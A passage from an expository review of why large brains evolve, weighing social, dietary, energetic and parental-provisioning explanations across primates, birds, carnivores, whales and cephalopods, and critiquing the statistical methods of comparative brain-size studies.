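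Field evidence gives this some support. *Pair-bond strength is consistent and related to partner responsiveness*, a study of a wild species in the crow family, found that a pair's bond strength was related to how the partners responded to each other. This makes it plausible that selection acts on attention to a partner, but the study doesn't show that such attention needs a larger brain.

Another possibility is that large brains favour pair bonds, instead of the reverse, because large-brained young need two parents to raise them. Shultz and Dunbar replied that ungulates that live in pairs have larger brains even though the fathers provide little or no care.

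They also proposed that primates may differ because monkeys and apes extended the kind of relationship found between mates to other members of the group, so each additional companion adds another relationship to manage. In most other mammals, a larger group may not add relationships in this way.

This revision made the social hypothesis harder to test, because it replaced the number of relationships with their quality after group size had failed to predict brain size outside primates. Shultz and Dunbar called the pair-bond result surprising, but they used one-tailed tests, which are appropriate only when researchers have predicted the direction of an effect. The results for carnivores, ungulates and birds would still be significant in a two-tailed test, so the choice matters less.

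Hardie and Cooney's results partly agree with theirs. Their estimates imply that strongly bonded birds have brains about 4% larger than weakly bonded ones, which fits the contrast between long-term and annual bonds. The results differ on solitary species, whose brains should be smaller than those of strongly bonded species if managing a partner is what requires a large brain. Hardie and Cooney studied about fourteen times as many bird species and accounted for foraging technique, so their result deserves more weight on this point. But they acknowledge that keeping the same mate may be a poor measure of how complex a bird's social life is, and their measure ignores relationships within flocks.

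### Carnivores, ungulates and whales

Studies of different animals may get different results because of their methods as much as because of the animals. Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, reduced this problem by running the same models on 83 primates and 85 carnivores. For social life, they used group size and a four-step scale of social cohesion, from solitary through pair-living to always living in groups. For ecology, they used type of diet, number of food types eaten, number of habitats used and home range size.

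In primates, all of the best models of whole-brain size included the number of food types. Most of them left out group size, and some had no social measure at all. In the models that included group size, its effect was significant but modest, and a doubling of group size was associated with a brain about 3% larger. This fits the conclusion that diet and group living both matter in primates, with stronger evidence for diet.

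In carnivores, neither social measure appeared in the best models. Chambers and colleagues concluded that ecology, especially home range size, shaped carnivore brains, but their evidence is weak. In the best whole-brain models, the only significant predictor apart from body mass was fertility, and species that have fewer young each year had larger brains. Home range predicted cerebellum size, but it was not significant in one of the best models. The published coefficients for the models of brain regions also include no term for body size or the rest of the brain, so the result may arise partly because large carnivores have both larger cerebellums and larger ranges.

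The cohesion scale may explain why Chambers and colleagues missed the effect of pair bonds that Shultz and Dunbar had found. It places pair-living on the second of four steps, and the models estimate the same change in brain size for each step. If brains are largest in pair-living species and smaller at both ends of the scale, such a model could fail to detect the effect. An earlier analysis by John Finarelli and John Flynn points to another explanation. They found that the association between social life and brain size in carnivores disappeared when they excluded the dog family.

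Pérez-Barbería, Shultz and Dunbar (2007), in *Evidence for coevolution of sociality and relative brain size*, had reached a compatible result by reconstructing changes along the family tree. Social life and brain size tended to evolve together in three orders of mammals, but one sometimes changed without the other, especially in carnivores. Ungulates fit a mixed explanation better, since both social system and diet predicted brain size in Shultz and Dunbar's best model for them.

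Among whales and dolphins, Fox, Muthukrishna and Shultz (2017) found in *The social and cultural roots of whale and dolphin brains* that the species with the largest brains live in mid-sized groups. Species that form huge pods had the next largest brains, and those usually seen alone or in short-lived groups had the smallest. Members of a mid-sized group can meet repeatedly and recognise one another, which may be impossible in a pod of hundreds. Species with larger brains for their body size also ate a wider range of prey.

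Muller and Montgomery (2019), in *Co‐evolution of cerebral and cerebellar expansion in cetaceans*, found no linear relationship between social complexity and the size of either the cerebrum or the cerebellum, but some evidence of a link with dietary variety. The study covered only 17 species and tested for linear relationships, so it does not rule out a peak in the size of either region at mid-sized groups.

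### Large brains without social groups

Cephalopods such as octopuses, squid and cuttlefish offer the strongest test of whether a large brain requires social life. They last shared an ancestor with vertebrates more than 500 million years ago. They have some of the largest brains for their body size among invertebrates, and some species use tools, solve problems and possibly play. Yet most live largely alone, die after breeding once and give their young little or no care. Many are cannibals, which makes groups hard to sustain.

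Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, assembled data on all 79 cephalopod species with comparable measurements of adult brains, about a tenth of living species. They preregistered their predictions, putting them on public record to guard against choosing predictions to fit the results. Using a version of Muthukrishna and colleagues' cultural brain model in which animals learn mainly by trial and error, they predicted that larger brains would go with richer and more complex habitats, and that brain size would be weakly, negatively or not at all related to social life.

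Brain size was the volume of the central nervous system, including the large optic lobes. Body size was the length of the mantle, the muscular sac that holds the animal's organs. The researchers looked for data on 115 variables, but only the data on habitat, depth and social life were complete enough for the main analysis. They classified each species as living either on or near the seafloor or in open water, recorded its minimum and maximum depth, and counted it as social if it usually formed schools.

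Seafloor species had larger brains than open-water species, by 0.58 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true difference is between 0.08 and 1.07. Species with a greater minimum depth had smaller brains, as did species that live in the deep sea or move there as adults. Basava and colleagues count shallow water and the seafloor as richer habitats because they generally offer more food and more varied life.

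Social species had smaller brains than solitary ones by 0.26 standard deviations, but the interval ran from −0.60 to 0.17, so the data are compatible with a moderate negative effect, no effect or a small positive one. The estimate was almost the same among the 54 species of squid, cuttlefish and their close relatives, so solitary, large-brained octopuses do not explain it. Eleven species that tolerate company without forming schools had larger brains than solitary species, although the interval for that difference also just included zero.

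The habitat result supports an ecological explanation, but only indirectly. Nobody measured how much food each species could obtain or how hard it was to catch, and living on the seafloor is a crude stand-in for both. Mantle length is also an imperfect measure of body size, because much of an octopus's bulk is in its arms. Octopuses, many of which live on the seafloor, could therefore appear to have larger brains for their size than squid do. Allowing for ancestry should remove some of this bias, and Basava and colleagues report that the ecological pattern also holds within squid and cuttlefish.

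Basava and colleagues do not interpret the association as causal. Complex habitats may have favoured larger brains, larger brains may have allowed cephalopods to move into such habitats, or habitat may be associated with another trait that evolved together with the brain. Even if habitat was the cause, the important demand may not have been finding food. Cephalopods have soft bodies, and all except the nautiluses lack an external shell. Many researchers think that avoiding predators drove the evolution of their camouflage and flexible behaviour.

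### Necessary, sufficient or only associated?

Group living is not necessary for a large brain. Octopuses evolved one without stable groups or pair bonds, whatever the correlations among cephalopods turn out to be. Among mammals, bears are solitary, but Chambers and colleagues note that their relative brain size increased about as much as that of the dog family. Supporters of the social hypothesis could count octopuses and bears as social because they deal with mates and rivals, but almost every animal does, so the hypothesis would no longer explain why some animals have larger brains than others.

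Group living is not enough to produce a large brain either. Live Science's *New Questions About Purpose of Big Brains*, reporting on Finarelli and Flynn's work, cites mongooses, which are usually social but have small brains. Social woodpeckers and the birds that gather in large, loose flocks also lack large brains. Outside primates, pair-bonding is a better candidate than group size for explaining large brains, but it does not hold as a general rule if Hardie and Cooney are right that strongly bonded birds have brains no larger than solitary ones.

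It is harder to tell whether ecological demands are necessary for large brains, because every animal has to find food and avoid being eaten, which leaves no lineage without those demands to examine. Some particular demands can be ruled out, though. Large brains do not require a diet of fruit, since octopuses and many large-brained carnivores eat other animals. They do not seem to require a varied diet either. Among the carnivores Chambers and colleagues studied, species that ate more kinds of food tended to have slightly smaller brains, though the effect fell just short of statistical significance.

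Present evidence suggests that a demanding environment is not enough for large brains to evolve. Among the reptiles in one study that Basava and colleagues review, relative brain size was unrelated to habitat complexity, and solitary species had larger brains than social ones. Development can also limit how brain size evolves under any selection pressure, as suggested by the small brains of precocial birds, which hatch relatively mature.

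Social and ecological pressures are both associated with large brains in some lineages, but neither guarantees them. The relevant social trait is group size in primates, pair bonds in ungulates, and mid-sized groups in whales and dolphins. The relevant ecological trait is diet in primates, foraging technique in birds, and habitat in cephalopods. Because these traits differ between lineages, a correlation found in primates is a poor basis for predicting what will enlarge another animal's brain.

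## Does rich food pay for a large brain or require one?

Fruit-eating primates have larger brains than leaf-eaters. This may be because fruit provides more energy than leaves and can fuel a large brain, or because fruit is harder to find and living on it requires a large brain. DeCasien adds in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size* that many fruits have protective skins that animals have to get through. Karin Isler and Carel van Schaik describe the same ambiguity in *How Humans Evolved Large Brains* (2014). A good diet may be an outside condition that lets the brain grow, or the result of an animal's skill at getting good food.

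### A smaller gut or a bigger energy budget

The best-known version of the energy explanation is the expensive tissue hypothesis, which Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed in 1995. The gut, like the brain, uses a lot of energy, and the human gut is smaller than expected for a primate of our size. Aiello and Wheeler argued that an animal that switches to easily digested food can manage with a smaller gut, and that the energy this saves can go to the brain without raising the animal's total energy use. In a sample of 18 monkeys and apes, species with larger brains had smaller guts, although Aiello and Wheeler acknowledged that their method was not ideal.

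Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011), in *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, looked for a trade-off between brain and gut in organ weights from 100 mammal species, 23 of them primates. They found no general trade-off, either in mammals as a whole or in primates. Allen and Kay, in *Dietary quality and encephalization in platyrrhine primates*, looked for indirect evidence by comparing diet quality with brain size in New World monkeys, since species with easily digested diets have small guts. The two were not significantly correlated after they allowed for shared ancestry.

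When experimenters bred guppies for large brains, the fish also developed smaller guts and had fewer young. This shows that selection can produce the trade-off, but most of the evidence from mammals suggests that it usually has not. Isler and van Schaik leave open the possibility that the trade-off helps to explain the difference between humans and other apes, but researchers cannot check this without better data on the body composition of apes.

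Navarrete and colleagues did find a different trade-off, in which mammals with more body fat had smaller brains. Isler and van Schaik suggest that fat and brains are alternative ways to survive a food shortage. An animal can carry reserves or work out where else to find food. Doing both is difficult because fat is heavy, so moving takes more energy and escape is slower. Humans are an exception, with large brains and plenty of fat, perhaps because walking on two legs lets them carry the extra weight with little energy.

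Isler and van Schaik had already proposed a broader explanation in *The Expensive Brain* (2009). Their expensive brain hypothesis holds that a lineage can support a larger brain either by taking in more energy or by using less for something else, such as digestion, movement, growth or reproduction. A smaller gut is then only one of many possible ways to save energy.

The energy supply also has to be steady. Heldstab, Isler and colleagues (2022), in *The economics of brain size evolution in vertebrates*, explain that an animal cannot cut its brain's energy use during a famine without risking permanent damage. Burning fat helps, but it meets only about 60% to 70% of the brain's needs. A species that eats well for ten months and starves for two may therefore be unable to support a brain that its average intake could fuel.

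There is evidence that animals support larger brains both by using more energy overall and by using less for other functions. Mammals that use more energy at rest tend to have larger brains, and humans use up to 800 kilocalories more per day than other apes. Evidence for the second is that birds with heavier flight muscles have smaller brains, and large-brained mammals reproduce more slowly. Larger-brained mammals take longer to raise their young if they bear one well-developed infant at a time, and have smaller litters if they bear several helpless young at once.

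These correlations still do not show whether rich food supplies the energy for a large brain or whether an animal needs a large brain to get rich food. An animal may use more energy because it eats better, and it may eat better because it is clever.

### Do lean seasons shrink brains or enlarge them?

Food shortages provide a better test, because the energy explanation and the cognitive buffer hypothesis predict opposite results. If energy limits brain size, species whose food runs short every year should have smaller brains. If large brains help animals cope with change, those species should have larger brains, because a flexible animal can switch to other foods or feeding places.

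A study of frogs supports the energy explanation. In *Seasonality and brain size are negatively associated in frogs*, Luo, Zhong and colleagues (2017) compared 30 species from the Hengduan Mountains in China. Frogs from places with more variable temperatures had smaller brains for their body size, although the result was only just statistically significant. Variation in rainfall and the length of the dry season made no detectable difference. Luo and colleagues suggest that temperature matters because it affects the supply of insects.

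*How hibernation in frogs drives brain and reproductive evolution in opposite directions* (Liao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) provides stronger evidence from 116 species of frogs and toads. The researchers measured the temperature below which each species stops moving, then used weather records to estimate how long it lies dormant each year. Species with longer dormancy had smaller brains and more body fat. Species with larger brains did not have smaller guts, which is further evidence against the expensive tissue hypothesis. Heldstab and colleagues cite a similar pattern in a study of 1,104 mammal species, in which hibernators had smaller brains than their non-hibernating relatives.

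Birds that stay in one place all year show the opposite pattern. Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016), in *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, measured the brains of 1,217 species and used satellite images to track how much plant growth in each species' range varied within and between years. Resident birds in more changeable places had larger brains for their body size, even after the researchers allowed for diet, social life and the time chicks take to develop. Environmental variation accounted for only about 4% of the variation in brain size overall, but 19% among woodpeckers and their relatives and 44% among owls.

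Sayol and colleagues could not tell whether birds evolved larger brains after moving to changeable places or whether only large-brained birds settled there. They argue that either would support the cognitive buffer hypothesis, because a large brain demands too much to persist without some benefit. Migratory birds, which escape the winter, had smaller brains than residents, and those that flew furthest had the smallest. This fits both explanations, because migrants have less need to find food in winter and also use a lot of energy flying.

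Grouse and their relatives did not fit the trend. Fristoe and Botero (2019) studied such exceptions in *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*. They found that birds living year-round in regions with harsh, unpredictable winters tend to have either very large or very small brains, with almost none in between. The small-brained species eat twigs, buds and conifer needles, which are easy to find even in snow but need a large gut to digest. They also have large bodies and produce many young, so their populations recover quickly after a bad winter.

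Fristoe and Botero checked that this split was unlikely to be chance by drawing 10,000 random samples from the world's resident birds. This method treats each species as independent, but grouse are close relatives, so the small-brained group may represent only a few separate evolutionary changes.

Isler and van Schaik distinguish between how much a primate's habitat changes over the year and how much the animal's own energy intake changes. With Janneke van Woerden, they found that species whose intake varies more have smaller brains. The pattern held separately for lemurs and their relatives, Old World primates and New World monkeys. By contrast, *Hominin geographical range dynamics and relative brain size* reports no correlation between primate brain size and the seasonality of the habitat itself.

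Isler and van Schaik's explanation is that two effects work against each other. Shortages make a large brain harder to support, but a large brain helps a monkey avoid shortages. Graber, van Schaik and Isler (2016) give the measure of this second effect:

buffering = seasonality of the habitat − seasonality the animal experiences

Suppose the food in a forest varies by 40% over the year, but a monkey's energy intake varies by only 10%. The monkey's buffering score is the difference, 30. In Old World and New World primates, larger-brained species had higher scores.

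This supports the cognitive buffer hypothesis less than it may seem to. If large-brained and small-brained species live in equally seasonal habitats, and the large-brained ones have steadier diets, subtraction alone will give them higher buffering scores. The score therefore adds little to the original finding about diets. As with fruit, it is also unclear whether a steady diet let the brain grow or a large brain kept the diet steady.

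The results may differ because the animals get through lean periods in different ways. A dormant frog can't use intelligence until spring, and a grouse surrounded by conifer needles has little need of it, but an owl has to keep hunting. Shortages seem to favour large brains only in animals that can use them to find enough food, although nobody has tested this across frogs, birds and primates together.

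### Are large-brained animals better at finding fruit?

Milton's argument assumes that a larger brain helps an animal find fruit efficiently. Hirsch, Kays and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter foragers do not forage smarter*, tested this on Barro Colorado Island, where Milton had studied her monkeys. They tracked 42 capuchins, spider monkeys, kinkajous and coatis. The kinkajou and the coati belong to the raccoon family and have smaller brains than the two monkey species.

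For part of the year, all four species on the island get most of their fruit from one kind of tree, *Dipteryx oleifera*. Its distinctive pink-purple flowers allowed the researchers to map nearly all the trees from drone photographs before the fruit ripened. When it did ripen, after a period when fruit had been scarce, all the animals faced the same problem of getting around the same set of trees.

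Each animal wore a collar that recorded its position every four minutes and also measured its movements, which let the researchers distinguish activity in a tree from rest. They ignored visits of less than a minute as too short for feeding. For each day they calculated:

path efficiency = time active in *Dipteryx* trees / distance travelled

An animal scores well if it spends a lot of time feeding for each kilometre it travels. The table gives averages for each species.

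| | Capuchin | Spider monkey | Kinkajou | Coati |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals tracked | 8 | 8 | 11 | 15 |
| Brain mass | 70 g | 105 g | 33 g | 44 g |
| EQ | 4.16 | 2.93 | 1.87 | 1.16 |
| *Dipteryx* trees visited per day | 8.3 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 11.6 |
| Active time in those trees per day | 83 min | 119 min | 76 min | 138 min |
| Distance travelled per day | 3.5 km | 3.1 km | 2.9 km | 3.5 km |

Dividing the average times by the average distances gives about 39 minutes per kilometre for both coatis and spider monkeys, 26 for kinkajous and 24 for capuchins. These figures are approximate because Hirsch and colleagues calculated efficiency separately for each day. In their statistical comparison, too, the monkeys were no more efficient than the coatis and kinkajous.

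The result did not change when the researchers corrected for other fruit in the animals' diets. They also looked at only the first two or four hours, when all the animals were hungriest, because a clever animal might eat its fill early and then rest or play, which would lower its score for the whole day. The monkeys had no advantage in those hours either. The animals were not wandering at random, since they visited between four and twelve *Dipteryx* trees a day on average, while simulated animals moving at random came across fewer than one.

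Hirsch and colleagues conclude that finding fruit trees and choosing routes between them did not drive the growth of primate brains. At the least, a coati can live on the same fruit as a spider monkey with less than half as much brain. They also cite Charles Janson and colleagues, who found that capuchins get fairly efficient routes from simple rules, without any sign of sophisticated route planning. Those rules are closer to the reactive rule in the maze example than to a search over routes.

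The study's four species come from only two lineages, so they provide a single comparison between primates and the raccoon family, which differ in much besides their brains. Time in a tree is also an imperfect measure of food eaten, since monkeys may eat faster or get more nutrition from each fruit. And a capuchin leaping through the canopy probably uses more energy per kilometre than a coati walking on the ground.

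The study also does not test the part of Milton's argument about remembering when trees bear fruit. When most of the fruit comes from a single species in a single season, an animal gains little from knowing when every species in the forest bears fruit. There is evidence that brown capuchins anticipate how much ripe fruit a tree will have, but Hirsch and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether better timing drove the evolution of larger brains.

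A large brain might also help an animal get at food that others cannot reach. Capuchins have the highest EQ of the four species and are the only ones researchers have seen using tools in the wild. Tool use could get an animal more food without shortening its routes, so the results count against one version of the ecological hypothesis but don't rule out extractive foraging as an explanation for large brains.

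### Who pays while the brain is growing?

An adult can use its brain to get food, but a young animal must fuel its brain before that brain is much help in finding food. The brain accounts for over 60% of a human newborn's resting energy use, a far larger share than in adults. Van Schaik, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*, call this the bootstrapping problem. Their proposed solution, the parental provisioning hypothesis, is that large brains can evolve only where parents supply the energy to grow them, through eggs, pregnancy, milk or food brought to the young.

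The strongest pattern in Hardie and Cooney's study is that precocial birds have small brains. This may be because their chicks have to feed themselves while their brains are still growing. Altricial parents feed their chicks until the brain has finished growing, at about the time the chicks leave the nest.

A comparison of 1,176 bird species supports the hypothesis. Brains were larger in species with altricial young, heavier eggs relative to the parent's size and fewer eggs per clutch. Among altricial species, brains were also larger where parents fed their young for longer. A statistical model based on parental provisioning explained 50% of the variation in relative brain size, compared with 38% for a model based on ecology and social life. Combining the two models raised this only to 57%. In the combined model, none of the social traits had a detectable effect, and the remaining ecological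 effects were weak.

The problems of adult life may still be important. Large-brained parents may be better at feeding their young, in which case provisioning is partly a result of brain size. Isler and van Schaik also warn that when a regression includes several related traits, the most accurately measured one tends to look like the strongest predictor, and an egg's weight is easier to measure than the complexity of a bird's social life.

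*Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates* (Song, Griesser and van Schaik, 2025) extended the argument to fish, amphibians and reptiles. Across 1,059 species, brains were larger in animals with larger newborns and warmer bodies, and each factor strengthened the effect of the other. Temperature matters because cooling slows the body's energy use much more than the brain's, so the brain uses a larger share of a colder animal's energy. Brains also work less well in the cold.

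Most sharks and rays are cold-blooded, yet their brains are about as large for their body size as those of precocial birds. Sharks and rays produce large young, and many keep their bodies warmer than the surrounding water.

Song and colleagues found that, in birds and mammals, energy use at rest had no direct effect on brain size once they accounted for body temperature. This complicates the earlier evidence about energy, since a faster metabolism and a larger brain may occur together only because both are associated with a warmer body.

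Body temperature helps explain why a mouse has a larger brain than a frog of the same size. It cannot explain much about differences in brain size among primates, because their temperatures vary little and humans are no warmer than their relatives.

### When thinking brings in enough energy

Heldstab and colleagues conclude that better thinking usually leads to larger brains only where it improves an animal's energy balance. A monkey that learns to open nuts can use the extra food to support the brain tissue that made this possible. A benefit that brings in no energy must improve survival or reproduction enough to make up for the energy a larger brain uses and the slower breeding that comes with it. Better survival may sometimes be enough, since *Slowly but Surely* (2025) found that young primates survive better in species with larger brains.

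This could explain why group living predicts brain size in some lineages and not in others. Social skill helps an animal get more energy when higher-ranking animals eat first, or when the young learn from their elders how to get food that is hard to obtain. Heldstab and colleagues would not expect social skill to lead to larger brains where it brings neither food nor a large gain in survival or reproduction.

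Isler and van Schaik's combined analysis of non-human primates seems to support giving energy the larger role. Lifespan and the stability of the diet together explained about 52% of the variation in relative brain size, and adding newborn weight raised this to 79%. Group size and help with raising young then added less than four percentage points. But they added these social factors last, so any variation that group size shares with diet or lifespan had already been attributed to diet or lifespan. Newborn weight may also partly reflect selection for a large brain.

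Heldstab and colleagues' conclusion is also hard to refute as a general rule, because it allows a large brain to evolve either by bringing in energy or by providing some other large enough benefit, which covers almost any case. It is more useful for predicting where brains will stay small, as in animals that hibernate or have to feed themselves from birth.

The evidence that energy limits brain size is now stronger than the evidence that finding fruit requires a large brain. This weakens the case that primates evolved large brains to find fruit, but not the case for foraging in general, since resident birds in changeable places do seem to benefit from larger brains. Because brain size depends on available energy as well as on the problems a lineage faces, a small brain doesn't show that those problems are easy. Heldstab and colleagues point out that group-living lemurs face social challenges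 similar to those of monkeys, yet have clearly smaller brains.

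## Why do studies of the same animals disagree?

DeCasien and Dunbar disagreed about group size although they studied many of the same primates. Several statistical problems make such disagreements likely, and some researchers now doubt that comparative studies can show why large brains evolved. Dunbar and Shultz (2023) reply in *Four errors and a fallacy* that the critics have been testing the wrong hypothesis.

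### How little body size leaves to explain

Bigger animals have bigger brains, regardless of diet or way of life. *Whatever you want* (Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind, 2019) estimated that body size accounts for 94% of the variation in brain size among 40 primate species. *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates* (Powell, Isler and Barton, 2017) used larger samples and a different calculation, and found 77% in one dataset and 73% in another. Adding five more factors (home range size, group size, diet, whether a species is active by day, and whether it lives on the ground) explained only another two or three percentage points.

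The few percent of variation that body size leaves unexplained can still mean large differences in brain size, because primate brains vary in size almost a thousandfold. Suppose the base-10 logarithms of brain size have a standard deviation of 0.6 (an invented figure). The unexplained 6% of the variation then has a standard deviation of about 0.15, so a species one standard deviation above expectation has a brain 40% larger than expected. But small errors in the data can easily change what seems to explain this variation.

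Rogell, Dowling and Husby (2019), in *Controlling for body size leads to inferential biases in the biological sciences*, reanalysed 34 studies of brain size and found a median correlation of 0.938 between brain and body. When all variables are standardised, the effect of a trait on brain size, with body size held constant, is

effect = (r(brain, trait) − r(body, trait) × r(brain, body)) / (1 − r(body, trait)²)

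where each r is a correlation. Suppose home range size correlates at 0.50 with both brain and body size, and brain and body correlate at 0.94. The effect is (0.50 − 0.47) / 0.75, or 0.04. If another set of field data puts the correlation between home range and body size at 0.55 and leaves the others unchanged, the effect becomes −0.02. A difference of 0.05 in one correlation has turned a positive effect into a negative one.

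Rogell and colleagues think that such reversals make many published conclusions unreliable. Walmsley and Morrissey (2021) disagree in *Causation, not collinearity*. They argue that whether wide-ranging species have large brains is a different question from whether their brains are large for their bodies, so the two answers can have opposite signs without either being wrong. Correlated predictors make estimates less precise but do not bias them.

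Walmsley and Morrissey trace the bias to wrong assumptions about cause. If a complex habitat favours larger bodies, and brains merely grow along with them, researchers have to control for body size to find out whether habitat affects the brain directly. But if the habitat favours larger brains, and bodies grow along with them, controlling for body size removes part of the effect researchers are looking for. Both may happen at once, in which case an ordinary regression gives the wrong answer whether or not it includes body size. In their cephalopod study, Basava and colleagues chose their controls after drawing a diagram of the causes and effects they assumed. The diagram lets readers dispute those assumptions but doesn't show that they are true.

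### Sixty-three models of the same primates

The proposed causes of large brains are also correlated with one another, so the apparent effect of one depends on which others are in the model. To measure how much this matters, Wartel and colleagues took six common predictors: the number of females in a group, the number of males, the percentage of fruit in the diet, lifespan, the age at which females mature, and how often researchers have reported innovations in the species. They ran a model for each of the 63 possible combinations, for the whole brain and again for the neocortex, always controlling for body weight.

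Each predictor appeared in 32 of the 63 models. The table shows how many times each was statistically significant in those 32 models. It omits the number of males, which was rarely significant.

| Predictor | Whole brain | Neocortex |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit in diet | 26 | 0 |
| Number of females | 4 | 32 |
| Lifespan | 26 | 6 |
| Age at female maturity | 2 | 11 |
| Innovation | 0 | 0 |

In analyses of the whole brain, the result for the number of females depended heavily on which other predictors were included. The p-value was 0.54, well above the usual threshold of 0.05, when the only other predictors were age at maturity and innovation, but it fell to 0.017 when all the others were included.

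Wartel and colleagues concluded that the evidence does not justify treating any hypothesis they examined as the main explanation. They were cautious even about the number of females, which predicted neocortex size in every model. Researchers have tested so many variables on the same few brains that some will look significant by chance.

That conclusion fairly identifies a main cause, but the results are more consistent than it may suggest. Fruit usually predicted whole-brain size and the number of females always predicted neocortex size, which is close to the division Shultz and Dunbar found in their review of 44 studies. Both columns use the same species and predictors, so the choice of brain measure alone can change the answer. But the 32 models all use the same 40 species, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. A sample that small also gives imprecise estimates when a model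 has up to seven predictors, including body weight.

Changing the data had larger effects. When Wartel and colleagues kept DeCasien's brain sizes but pooled the figures for diet and group size from several sources, fruit was no longer significant. When they kept DeCasien's predictors but used other brain measurements, group size became significant and diet did not. They also recalculated Dunbar's prediction of 150 for human group size, using more data and correcting for ancestry, and got 22, with a 95% interval from almost zero to more than 300 million.

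### Same species, different field data

Powell and colleagues tested whether the source of the field data matters. They paired the same brain volumes with two compilations of primate behaviour and ecology, each covering about a hundred species. Even when they restricted both compilations to the same species, the only significant ecological or social predictor was leaf-eating in one and home range size in the other. They also used the same statistical method and list of predictors for both, so the disagreement had to come from the field data and body weights.

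Home range size was the most consistent predictor of brain size in the full datasets. It appeared in all seven best-fitting models, with larger brains in species that range more widely. Group size appeared in two, and only alongside home range, diet and daytime activity. Leaf-eating also predicted smaller brains when the researchers counted only species with guts specialised for leaves as leaf-eaters. But when they split the data into two samples with no species in common, leaf-eating was significant in one and no predictor was significant in the other. Powell and colleagues therefore declined to name ranging as the cause of large brains. Fruit-eaters tend to range further than leaf-eaters, so the effects of diet and home range are hard to separate.

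They found that brain size was clearly associated with group size only among the species in Heinz Stephan's 1981 collection, which most of Dunbar's work relied on. For those species, the best model in both datasets included group size and leaf-eating. They were still measuring the volume of the whole brain, so the choice of species can produce an association with group size even without switching to the neocortex. DeCasien and Dunbar may have disagreed partly because they sampled different primates.

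Field data vary partly because group size and home range vary within a species. In one population of yellow baboons, groups ranged from 8 to 44 animals. Across baboon populations, estimates of group size differ about 20-fold and estimates of home range about 100-fold, yet a comparative study usually uses a single value for each species.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a group. Dunbar and Shultz point out that databases list orangutans as solitary because they usually forage alone, although neighbours know and tolerate one another in communities of about 14. Hamadryas baboons live in harems of 5 to 15, which belong to clans of 30 to 50, which in turn belong to bands of 100 to 150, so the choice of level can change a species' recorded group size tenfold.

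This objection is fair when data are careless, but Dunbar and Shultz support the figure of 14 partly by noting that it puts orangutans exactly where their neocortex size predicts. Choosing a definition because it fits the hypothesis would make the test circular. The objection also applies less to Powell and colleagues, who used the larger of the sleeping and foraging groups in one dataset and an equivalent measure in the other.

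Measuring only whole-brain size can miss evolutionary changes in parts of the brain. Primates active by day, for example, have relatively large visual regions and relatively small regions for smell. These differences partly cancel out, so an important change in how the animals process information may barely affect total brain size.

### The same problems in birds

Birds provide far more species, but Hooper, Brett and Thornton (2022), in *Problems with using comparative analyses of avian brain size to test hypotheses*, found similar problems. They compared published measurements for over a thousand species. The range of brain sizes reported for the maroon-bellied parakeet covered 159 of the 1,473 species in their sample. Most of the variation within species probably reflects real differences between individual birds. Some is error, such as a fairywren listed at 0.98 grams when other sources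 give 9.8.

Hooper and colleagues then modelled brain size in 59 species of Corvides, a group of songbirds that includes the crows. When they measured environmental change by temperature alone, it had no detectable effect, and resident species had larger brains than nomadic ones. When they used Sayol and colleagues' broader index, species in more changeable environments had larger brains, and the difference between residents and nomads disappeared. The second model covered only 46 species, so the smaller sample may explain part of the change.

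The result also depended on how the researchers classified species. Jackdaws, for example, migrate in some regions and stay put in others. When the researchers counted such partial migrants as residents, the p-value for the effect of environmental change rose from 0.03 to 0.055, so the effect was no longer statistically significant.

Yet the estimated effects hardly moved. Hooper and colleagues acknowledge this, and it weakens their claim that they could have drawn contradictory conclusions. Two studies that estimate nearly the same effect don't contradict each other merely because their p-values fall just either side of the significance threshold. Some of the disagreement in this field comes from treating that threshold as the line between a real cause and no cause.

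### Large groups or large brains first?

Better data would not settle whether larger groups led to larger brains or the reverse, because both histories could produce the same species and the same correlation. One monkey species might live in groups of 50 in open country and have a large brain, while a relative lives in groups of ten in dense forest and has a smaller one. Perhaps large groups were safer from predators in the open, and brains grew because monkeys that coped well with many companions left more offspring. Or perhaps brains grew first because larger ones helped the monkeys remember where to find fruit, and this later allowed them to hold larger groups together in the open.

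Researchers can sometimes work out whether group living or brain size changed first by reconstructing changes along the family tree. According to Dunbar and Shultz, this worked for carnivores and hoofed mammals, in which a change to group living tended to come before a change in brain size. In primates, the two always appear to change together, so the method cannot show which came first. Dunbar and Shultz suggest that one may have followed the other too quickly for the method to detect. This is possible, but the explanation would work equally well if brain size had changed first.

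### Have the critics tested the wrong hypothesis?

Dunbar and Shultz mainly argue that their critics confuse what selected for large brains with what constrained them, building on Dunbar's argument that diet permits a large brain without being the reason for it. They add that the real contrast is between animals that solve ecological problems alone and those that solve them as a group.

Hooper and colleagues also reject a strict rivalry between social and ecological explanations. Powell and colleagues accept the distinction between selection and constraint in principle, but ask how a comparative study could tell them apart. They argue that if diet mattered only as a source of energy, it should predict brain size better than home range does, but in their data it did not.

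A more technical objection is that the critics predicted the wrong variable. Dunbar and Shultz argue that brain size limits group size in living animals, so researchers should predict group size from brain size. When they did this with DeCasien's data, brain size was a significant predictor and diet was not. Dunbar repeated the objection in 2026, writing that the two studies that found no link between brain size and group size had tested constraints instead of selection.

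Swapping the variables cannot explain those null results. In an ordinary regression, the test of the link between brain size and group size gives the same p-value whichever is the outcome, provided the other variables stay the same. Dunbar and Shultz's table shows this, with a p-value of 0.001 in both directions. The swap does change the question about diet to whether fruit-eating predicts group size, and a negative answer to that doesn't show that fruit-eating has no effect on brains. More seriously, Dunbar and Shultz analysed DeCasien's data three times and could not reproduce the original null result for group size.

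Dunbar and Shultz recommend path analysis because it can compare many possible arrangements of causes. In their preferred arrangement, brain size influences both group size and diet. They then reverse the arrows to infer what happened in the past, and conclude that group living selected for large brains. The same reversal would make fruit-eating a cause of large brains, but they interpret diet as a constraint because of their theory, not the path analysis. Powell and colleagues had already objected that path analysis cannot discover causes from correlations.

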